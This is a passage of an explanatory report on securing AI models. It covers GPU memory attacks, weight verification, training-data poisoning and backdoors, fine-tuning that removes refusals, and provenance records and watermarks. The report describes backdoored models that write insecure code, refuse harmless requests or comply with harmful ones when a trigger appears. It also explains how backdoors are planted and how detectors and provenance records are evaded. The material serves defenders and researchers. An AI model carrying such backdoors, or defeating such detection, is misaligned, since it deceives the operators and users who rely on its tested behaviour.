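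NVIDIA responded with guidance in August 2026. A summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, advises administrators not to treat error correction as a complete defence and to turn on the IOMMU, a part of the host computer that restricts which memory a device can reach. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. Lin and colleagues still reached the host with the IOMMU on, using the one exploitable triple flip they found while error correction was running. Their other route, through double flips, needed the IOMMU off, so turning it on leaves attackers dependent on triple flips, which are much rarer.

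Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which preparing an attack tends to cause. However, the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and triple flips may not register at all. Lin and colleagues also suggest stronger error correction, which would probably use more memory and reduce speed. They also suggest protections built into the memory or its controller. One such protection counts how often programs open each row, so that the memory can refresh the neighbouring rows in time.

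### Checking the model on the GPU

Another option is to hash the weights again once they are in GPU memory. A check on the CPU would miss any change made while the weights are being copied to the GPU. Two systems published in 2025 detect such changes by calculating the hash on the GPU.

Sentry, the system built by Gan and Ghodsi, achieved its 269-fold speed-up with a hash function called SHA3. With the widely used SHA-256, the gain on the same card was at most about 30-fold, because ordinary processors have special instructions for that function. The Sentry method that used the least memory needed an extra 54 megabytes for the largest model tested, which had 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 gigabytes. The software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi designed it to detect tampering that happens before the weights reach graphics memory, and they assume that the machine doing the check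 is secure.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, focus on larger models and repeated checks. They state that their method cuts verification of a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. The arithmetic is plausible, because a recent connection between a server and its GPU carries about 32 gigabytes a second, so the transfer alone takes about three seconds. A model too large for one GPU's memory must be processed in pieces or across several GPUs, which adds complexity.

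Repeating the check while the model runs would catch a Rowhammer flip in the weights. One example in their paper repeats it every 30 seconds. The model could still give wrong answers between checks, and the hash would not cover other data in graphics memory, such as the tables that GPUThor altered to take over the host. An attacker who controls the GPU's software could also report a false result. Spoczynski and Melara plan to prevent this with TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the protected virtual machine to the GPU, but their current version has no hardware attestation.

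### Security levels and developers' commitments

RAND grouped these and many other measures into five security levels, based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys |
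| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware caps on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Their opinions ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offered the levels as a rough guide and said explicitly that they are not a compliance standard.

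In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with input from AI companies and government partners, is still at an early stage. Its first revision concentrates on work that developers must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. RAND has also drawn up five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they spread through documents, conversations and people's memories.

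Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced those versions in February (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments, including protection at one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if competitors match them.

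The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the ASL-3 protections continue and that security must now cover insiders. For the industry, the policy recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. Mowshowitz approves of both. However, a recommendation to an industry is much weaker than a promise by one company, and Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public targets it will grade itself against.

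Outsiders can check only part of that grading. Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps govern the company. The secrecy is reasonable, but it makes customers and governments rely heavily on the company's own account. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its periodic risk reports. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic classed the theft or malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

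The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and does not use RAND's levels. For the most capable models, it asks each signatory to state which attackers its security should withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It recommends measures including a register of every stored copy of the weights, encryption and, where appropriate, confidential computing, but signatories can use others that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts a model from these security requirements if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would then have little reason to steal it.

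## Changing a model's behaviour by training it, and how to resist that

A signature does not protect against poisoned training, which happens before the developer signs the file. It also does not stop anyone who has the weights from fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the outputs in its examples more likely. If the same odd behaviour always follows a rare phrase in the examples, the weights that best fit the data will make the output depend on that phrase.

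In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a model to name capital cities and ignore wrong guesses in the question. In some training examples, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the answer to agree with the guess. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the finished model answered Lima. With the phrase in front, it answered Quito. Khilar's models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, so normal use would not reveal the backdoor.

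Guessing the phrase is impractical because models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. The trigger took effect early in the network, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through, and appeared to use the components that normally handle the output language. If other backdoors also reuse ordinary components, defenders may not be able to find them by searching a model for components that don't belong there.

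### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and training sets grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

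The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, making the models produce gibberish after the trigger. The team counted a rise of 50 in perplexity as a success, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in every model where the attack succeeded. The 250 documents made up about one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of harmless examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The number needed varies with the method and the behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned small add-on sets of weights and found that five poisoned examples produced no working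 backdoor. The most effective trigger worked 28% of the time after 15 examples, 53% after 20 and every time after 25.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a very narrow behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. An attacker could use it only to disrupt a service. The team also made a model switch from English to German, which is still far simpler than quietly favouring certain job applicants. More complicated behaviour may need more documents. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. The study suggests that planting a backdoor takes little effort, but it did not test whether one planted in pretraining, the long first stage of training, survives the safety training that comes before release.

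Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training, but common filters may test for the wrong property. One such filter discards text that a language model finds improbable, because triggers are assumed to look strange. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried this on data advertised as improving a model's test scores. When the filter was allowed to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none of those whose trigger was a meaning instead of a fixed phrase. The poisoned examples looked more ordinary than the clean ones. A second filter searched for examples that a partly trained model still predicted badly, and it almost always ranked clean examples as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Reversing the ranking would have worked in this test, but a developer facing an unknown attack would not know whether to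 reverse it.

### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built models that need no trigger phrase, because quantisation itself activates the bad behaviour.

Quantisation rounds many nearby values to the same stored code, so each original weight can shift a little without changing the quantised copy. An attacker can therefore train the bad behaviour out of the full-precision model while leaving it in the quantised copy.

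Earlier attacks worked only on simple rounding. GGUF's most popular methods choose the scale for a whole block of weights together, which makes it impractical to calculate exactly how far each weight can move. Egashira and colleagues found that approximate limits were good enough. They tested three models and nine GGUF types, and reported these differences between the full-precision and quantised versions:

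| Planted behaviour | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7 percentage points |
| Inserting content chosen by the attacker | 85.0 percentage points |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1 percentage points |

An attacker could target all nine types with one published model, so switching from one type to another is not much of a defence.

This behaviour should be easier to find than an ordinary backdoor, since it appears without a secret phrase. The recruitment firm can run its safety tests on the exact quantised file it plans to use. Those tests still have to check for the harmful behaviour itself, because a copy that writes insecure code could do well on general knowledge questions.

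### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A firm that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner designed at Microsoft for this situation. The scanner works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of the output reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and places each one in front of a few simple questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any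 of them changes the answers enough. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model, without running the suspect model, and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. It then finds the token that stands out most from the pattern in a few clean fine-tunes of the original model. For the capital-city example, it returned "ledger".

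In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They inserted each of some 24,000 candidate trigger tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This takes about 3.6 million runs per model, and the tester has to know what behaviour to look for.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method for testers who cannot read a model's weights. The method repeatedly feeds the model's output back to it as the next prompt and checks whether a backdoor activates.

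| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Weight comparison, Khilar | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors; 0 of 8 trained to evade the test | 0 of 6 clean models, after adjusting for differences in training |
| Candidate ranking, Hughes and colleagues | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many harmless tokens scored highly on some models |
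| *Output-to-Input Loops* | 2.16% of test rounds; none in one of six models | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

The scanner has the most convincing results, because it needs only the model's files and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. On a site with very few poisoned models, even a much lower false-alarm rate would make most flags wrong.

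Hughes and colleagues always included the real trigger in their list of candidates, so their result measures how well the ranking works once someone has thought of the trigger. On one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random, harmless tokens also produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. Automated searches that could construct any phrase found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the trigger.

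Khilar's perfect score came from two models with fewer than half a billion weights. An attacker who knew the test could train the model to keep the measurement it relies on low, without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

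Triggers that are topics are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Microsoft (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences and acknowledges that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

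An operator can also watch for a backdoor activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that activation probes, which read a model's internal values, have scored above 0.99 on the same scale in test models without being given the trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods scored above 0.94 on a simple, well-learned trigger, but those that read internal values did less well on a trigger based on context. The operator would still have to stop the output in time.

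No detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs do not cover attackers who can only poison training data, so detection may still be possible in that more common case.

Finding a backdoor does not mean a firm can remove it. Anthropic showed in 2024 that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that training against known bad outputs made backdoors harder to detect. More specialised training has since done better in tests. A firm that finds a backdoor would still be safer switching to a different model than trying to repair its current one.

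### Why a little retraining removes refusals

Developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and that knowledge stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around existing abilities. Training on a few more examples can therefore bring back an ability that seemed to have gone, because undoing the refusals takes far less data than teaching the model a subject.

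In the same year, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it. The recruitment firm could accidentally weaken its model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on old letters to candidates. It should repeat its safety tests afterwards, since the developer's results apply only to the original model.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models withstand this. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. They ignored any result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attack could otherwise seem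 successful even if it had wrecked the model. When they maximised harm alone, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the score, but by much less. Larger size did not protect models from these attacks. A model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, while an 8-billion-weight model from the same family reached 0.83 under the same type of attack.

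### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer who publishes weights has to build any protection into the model before release. TAR, a method introduced in 2024, does this by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusting the weights so that the safeguards still work afterwards.

TAR has done poorly in later tests. Hossain and colleagues tested the model released by TAR's developers and found that its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected version's. However, even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected version. About eight points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format and the rest from wrong answers. When the team applied TAR to three models, the average harm score under attack fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not improve on the others. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR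 out of their comparison, partly because earlier studies had found similar failures.

Developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which the best result under outside testing was several hundred steps. The results differ partly because developers choose the attack settings they test, while a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

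The defences do somewhat better against a restricted attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful, then tuned a defence called Booster against it. The harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could impose such limits, so Booster may be more useful to it than against someone with a private copy of the weights, who has no reason to accept them.

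### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of the model, so that an attacker would have nothing to revive. They searched the training data for terms associated with these weapons and sent any document containing at least two of them to a classifier. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

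They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with questions on related but harmless biology, to avoid testing for dangerous knowledge directly. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defences in the comparison withstood, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

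The attacker in this test used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so one with more resources could go further. An easier attack is to supply dangerous information in the prompt or through a search tool, which the filtered models could still use. Another defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

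Filtering is still the most promising remedy for open weights, at least for specialised knowledge that few ordinary users need. It probably cannot stop a model from writing a deceptive payroll email, because writing an honest one takes the same skill. Developers must also choose it before training begins, and the models in this study were much less capable than today's best. TamperBench measured whether models would comply, while O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

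### Screening fine-tuning jobs

A provider that fine-tunes a closed model for customers has more control than a developer who publishes weights. It can inspect the training examples, reject a job, add its own safety examples, and test the new model before releasing it. Because the weights never leave its servers, it can also run classifiers on the model's conversations after release.

Inspecting training examples one at a time misses harm that comes from their combination. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers can construct data that changes a model's behaviour without setting off the provider's moderation, for example by hiding a backdoor in the data. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. A provider that tests such a model without the trigger may see only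 refusals. It therefore cannot rely on screening the fine-tuning job and has to keep monitoring how customers use the model.

| Remedy | Retraining it withstood | Loss of ordinary ability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | None of the full-strength tests | 45% to 18% on MMLU-Pro | Fails despite the heavy loss |
| Booster, tuned for a weak attack | 64 steps with 2% harmful data, on one model | 8 points on MMLU-Pro on a different model | Fails against stronger attacks |
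| Filtering pretraining data | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | None observed | Information supplied in the prompt |
| Screening fine-tuning jobs | No set amount; the provider can refuse a job | None, as the original model stays the same | Data that looks harmless; useless for open weights |

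## Signed records of where a generated file came from

When the recruitment firm generates a picture for a job advertisement, the picture leaves the provider's servers as an ordinary image file. A provenance record can help a stranger find out where the picture came from, as long as the record stays attached to the file. Signing or encrypting the model's weights does not help with this.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a widely used standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. The standard covers photographs and edited files as well as AI output. Adobe Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras support it.

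### What a record contains

C2PA (2026) defines the format in version 2.3 of its specification. A record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file. For a generated image, these can include the action that produced it, the software used, and a "source type" that identifies the image as the output of a trained model. A camera might add details about itself and where it took the photograph.

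One assertion contains a hash of the file, which ties the record to that file only. C2PA calls this a hard binding. The record usually sits inside the file, so the hash must skip the part that holds the record.

The software then lists all the assertions in a single claim and signs it, so one signature covers every assertion, much as one signature covers every file in a signed model folder. An editor can later redact an assertion, for example to hide where a photographer was working, but must declare the redaction in the new claim.

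Anyone can create a key and sign a record, so software that checks records also needs a list of trusted signers. C2PA's list names the authorities that may issue certificates to makers of cameras and software. To get a certificate, a product must pass C2PA's conformance and security evaluation, and its maker may have to supply further evidence, such as hardware attestation. The signer is therefore usually a product or a company, and the record may not identify the person who used the product.

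The current list replaced an interim one, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Files signed under the interim list still count as valid under the older rules if the certificate was valid when they were signed.

Certificates expire, but people may want to check a photograph decades later. The signing software can send a hash to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed record of the time. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the standard, a checker can then confirm that the certificate was valid when the file was signed, even if it has since expired.

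### One image through an edit, a screenshot and an upload

Suppose the firm's image generator supports C2PA and produces a picture of an office. A designer brightens the picture, a colleague takes a screenshot of it, and someone uploads it to a social network. What a checker reports depends on the software at each step:

| What happened to the picture | What a checker reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing since generation | AI-generated, with the name of the generator |
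| Edited in software that supports C2PA | An edit to an AI-generated original |
| Edited in other software | A mismatch between file and record, or no record |
| Captured in a screenshot | No record |
| Compressed during upload | A mismatch or no record, unless the platform signs a new one |

Brightening the picture changes its hash, so the original record no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard adds a second record with a new hash, a description of the edit and a reference to the first record. Other software may leave the old record in place, and the checker then reports the same mismatch whether the designer adjusted the brightness or replaced somebody's face.

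A screenshot copies the picture but none of the data attached to the file. Uploading can have a similar effect because platforms often compress images. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that compressing an image or changing its format invalidates the hash even if the picture looks the same.

Removing a record therefore takes no skill. C2PA suggests keeping a copy of the record in an online repository and using the picture itself to find it. The link between them, which C2PA calls a soft binding, can be a watermark containing an identifier. The link can instead be a fingerprint, which is a value calculated from the content that also identifies near-duplicates. Soft bindings can survive compression, but they are less exact than a hash. Nemecek and colleagues cite a warning that attackers could craft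 a picture to match someone else's record.

### What a valid record establishes

A valid record shows that the holder of a particular key signed the statements about the file and that neither the file nor the statements have changed since, but not that the statements are true. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications cover only whether the statements belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering.

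Accurate statements can also mislead. A camera can correctly record when and where it photographed a staged scene, or a generated picture on a computer screen.

An AI company's signature also doesn't prove that AI created the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the example of people who use its model, Claude, to proofread, translate or convert their own work. The resulting file can carry Claude's mark even though the ideas or text came from a person.

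A viewer can infer very little from a missing record. Using the standard is optional, and someone who runs an open-weight image generator on their own computer can leave the record out. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 18% of AI image generators used labelling standards of this kind.

Signed records are most useful to publishers who want people to recognise their work. The UK government was trialling them on some of its own content in October 2026, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. A forger could not sign as the government. Records are much weaker against someone who wants to hide where a picture came from, because that person can remove them.

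### When the record contradicts a watermark

A dishonest person can attach a misleading record instead of removing one. Nemecek and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a file can carry both a watermark identifying it as AI-generated and a valid record describing only human editing.

Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, and added to each an invisible watermark made by Meta. They then made two versions of every image, each with its own signed record. One record disclosed that AI had generated the image. The other listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the source type. Both records were valid because the C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that an image came from AI.

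The team submitted one of the images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site labeled the image AI-generated when the first record was attached and human-edited when the second was attached. It does not check for watermarks, so it could not report the contradiction.

It did warn that it did not recognise the signer, because the team had made its own certificate. Nemecek and colleagues argue that an approved commercial editor could produce the same contradiction without this warning. This seems plausible, but they did not test such an editor.

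The proposed repair is to check the record and the watermark together. If a valid record does not mention AI but a detector finds an AI watermark, the checker reports a conflict. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test files, 2,000 of which had such a conflict. The researchers had compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of 1,500 of those 2,000 files before signing them.

The perfect score mainly shows that this watermark survived these changes. The team wrote all the records and used one type of watermark. Every image was AI-generated, so the test could not measure how often the method would flag honest work. For example, a photographer might remove a lamp post with an AI tool that adds a watermark. If the photographer's editing software recorded the change only as an edit, the checker would report a conflict even though most of the picture was a real photograph.

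The repair also requires a working detector for the watermark, and companies do not always make theirs public. Anthropic, for instance, offers its text watermark detector only to selected organisations. If the watermark is gone, the misleading record is the only evidence left.

Nemecek and colleagues also suggest that C2PA could require software to look for an existing watermark before signing a file. This would help people who only check the record. But makers of cameras and editors would need access to other companies' detectors, and a detector's mistakes could prevent people from signing genuine photographs.

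### Whether platforms keep and show records

Most people will never upload a picture to a checking site, so records can inform the public only if platforms preserve and display them. There is little public evidence of how reliably platforms do this. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports TikTok's July 2026 announcement that it was joining C2PA's steering committee. The announcement suggests that TikTok supports the standard, but it does not show whether TikTok's app preserves records when it compresses a video.

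Nemecek and colleagues tested the Verify site but not the platforms' own moderation systems, which may use other evidence. They knew of no platform that compared the records it displayed with the results of a watermark detector.

Someone who doubts a picture can try to find the original file and check its signed record. OpenAI has a public verification tool, linked from *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, and Anthropic offers a free checker for records it issued. These checks work only if the person can find a copy that still has its record.

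### The EU's marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce so that software can identify them as AI-generated. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for can be exempt.

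In the recruitment example, the provider must mark the picture of the office. The firm needs to add a visible label only if the picture counts as a deepfake, for instance because it convincingly misrepresents a real office.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that deadline has passed. Article 99 allows fines for breaching Article 50 of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

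The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* helps companies meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The code combines signed metadata with watermarks because a watermark may survive a screenshot, which removes the signed record. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, lists further commitments for providers, who must offer a way to detect their marks, present the results clearly and test the system before release.

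Anthropic's newer Claude models embed a watermark in the text they generate, and Claude also attaches C2PA records to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. Anthropic applies these marks worldwide, although some cloud platforms do not support the file records. It warns that heavy editing or translation can remove the text watermark, and that very short passages may be too short for reliable detection.

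These marks can appear where the law does not require them. According to Revera's *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content*, the Commission's final guidelines of 20 July treat AI translation as standard editing, which is exempt. A translation by Claude can still carry a watermark.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the section for providers. Midjourney and xAI, which offer image generators, were not on the list. The law still applies to companies that do not sign, but they have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Signatories have a more predictable route to demonstrating compliance because the Commission and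 the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate.

### California's transparency law

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect at the start of August 2026. It requires providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. Each disclosure must give, directly or through a link, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier.

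California amended the law within weeks. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed a threshold that had limited the law to systems with more than one million monthly users. The law now covers any provider whose generative system is publicly accessible in the state, with some exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

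SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the bill's author argues that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. The EU code instead encourages providers to offer an optional visible label.

The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and it must work with widely recognised industry standards. C2PA is an obvious candidate, but a C2PA record alone is unlikely to meet the first requirement because a screenshot removes it, so providers will probably need watermarks as well.

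Providers must also offer a free tool for checking these disclosures, although they can direct users to a suitable tool from another company. The tool generally must not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless the person concerned has agreed.

From 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to let users inspect provenance information without leaving the platform, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). Some cameras and other recording devices will have to add such information from 2028. CalMatters, which tracks California legislation, reports that from January, sites that host generative systems will also be barred from knowingly offering ones that leave out the required disclosures.

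The law is less effective once someone has modified a licensed system. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has made the provider's system non-compliant, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers do not have to monitor licensees, so someone who downloads an image generator and switches off its disclosures may never receive a notice.

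## Watermarks in generated images and text

A watermark is a faint pattern in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, so unlike a signed record, it can survive a screenshot or a copy-and-paste. However, the evidence it provides is statistical. A detector measures how unlikely the pattern would be if nobody had put it there, whereas a signature either matches or fails.

### Counting green words

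One of the simplest text watermarks comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the hash to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes every green token more likely. The same token always produces the same split, so a detector can rebuild the lists from the text without running the model.

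In the main example, the software multiplied the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance. A red token that had a 99.9% chance still has about 99.3%, so the method has little effect where only one word makes sense.

Someone writing without the lists should use green tokens about half the time. If a passage has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector calculates

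z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, of which 100 would be expected to be green by chance, and the detector counts 130. The standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z is 30/7.07 = 4.2. The detector would flag this passage at the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, which unmarked text should exceed about once in 30,000 passages.

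That figure assumes that tokens are independent of each other, which isn't quite true. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time, even if it has no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting a repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found that the z-score is only an approximation and gives more false positives than the formula predicts.

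In a test on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, the detector found 98.4% of the watermarks. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, such as text the model had memorised. The method's main weakness is that it distorts the writing by making the model favour words it would otherwise have used less often.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids most of this distortion by changing only how the software makes its random choices. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token:

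1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key.
2. It uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
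5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Suppose the recruitment firm's model is writing to a candidate and has reached "We were". With invented scores, the draw might look like this:

| Word | Times drawn | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| pleased | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| glad | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delighted | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| happy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

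In the first round, "glad" beats one "pleased" and "delighted" beats another. The other two pairs tie, and a random choice advances the third "pleased" over "happy" and the second "glad" over "delighted". In the second round, "delighted" and "pleased" each beat a "glad", and "pleased" wins the final. Its three scores average 0.67, while a word chosen without the tournament would average 0.5 in the long run.

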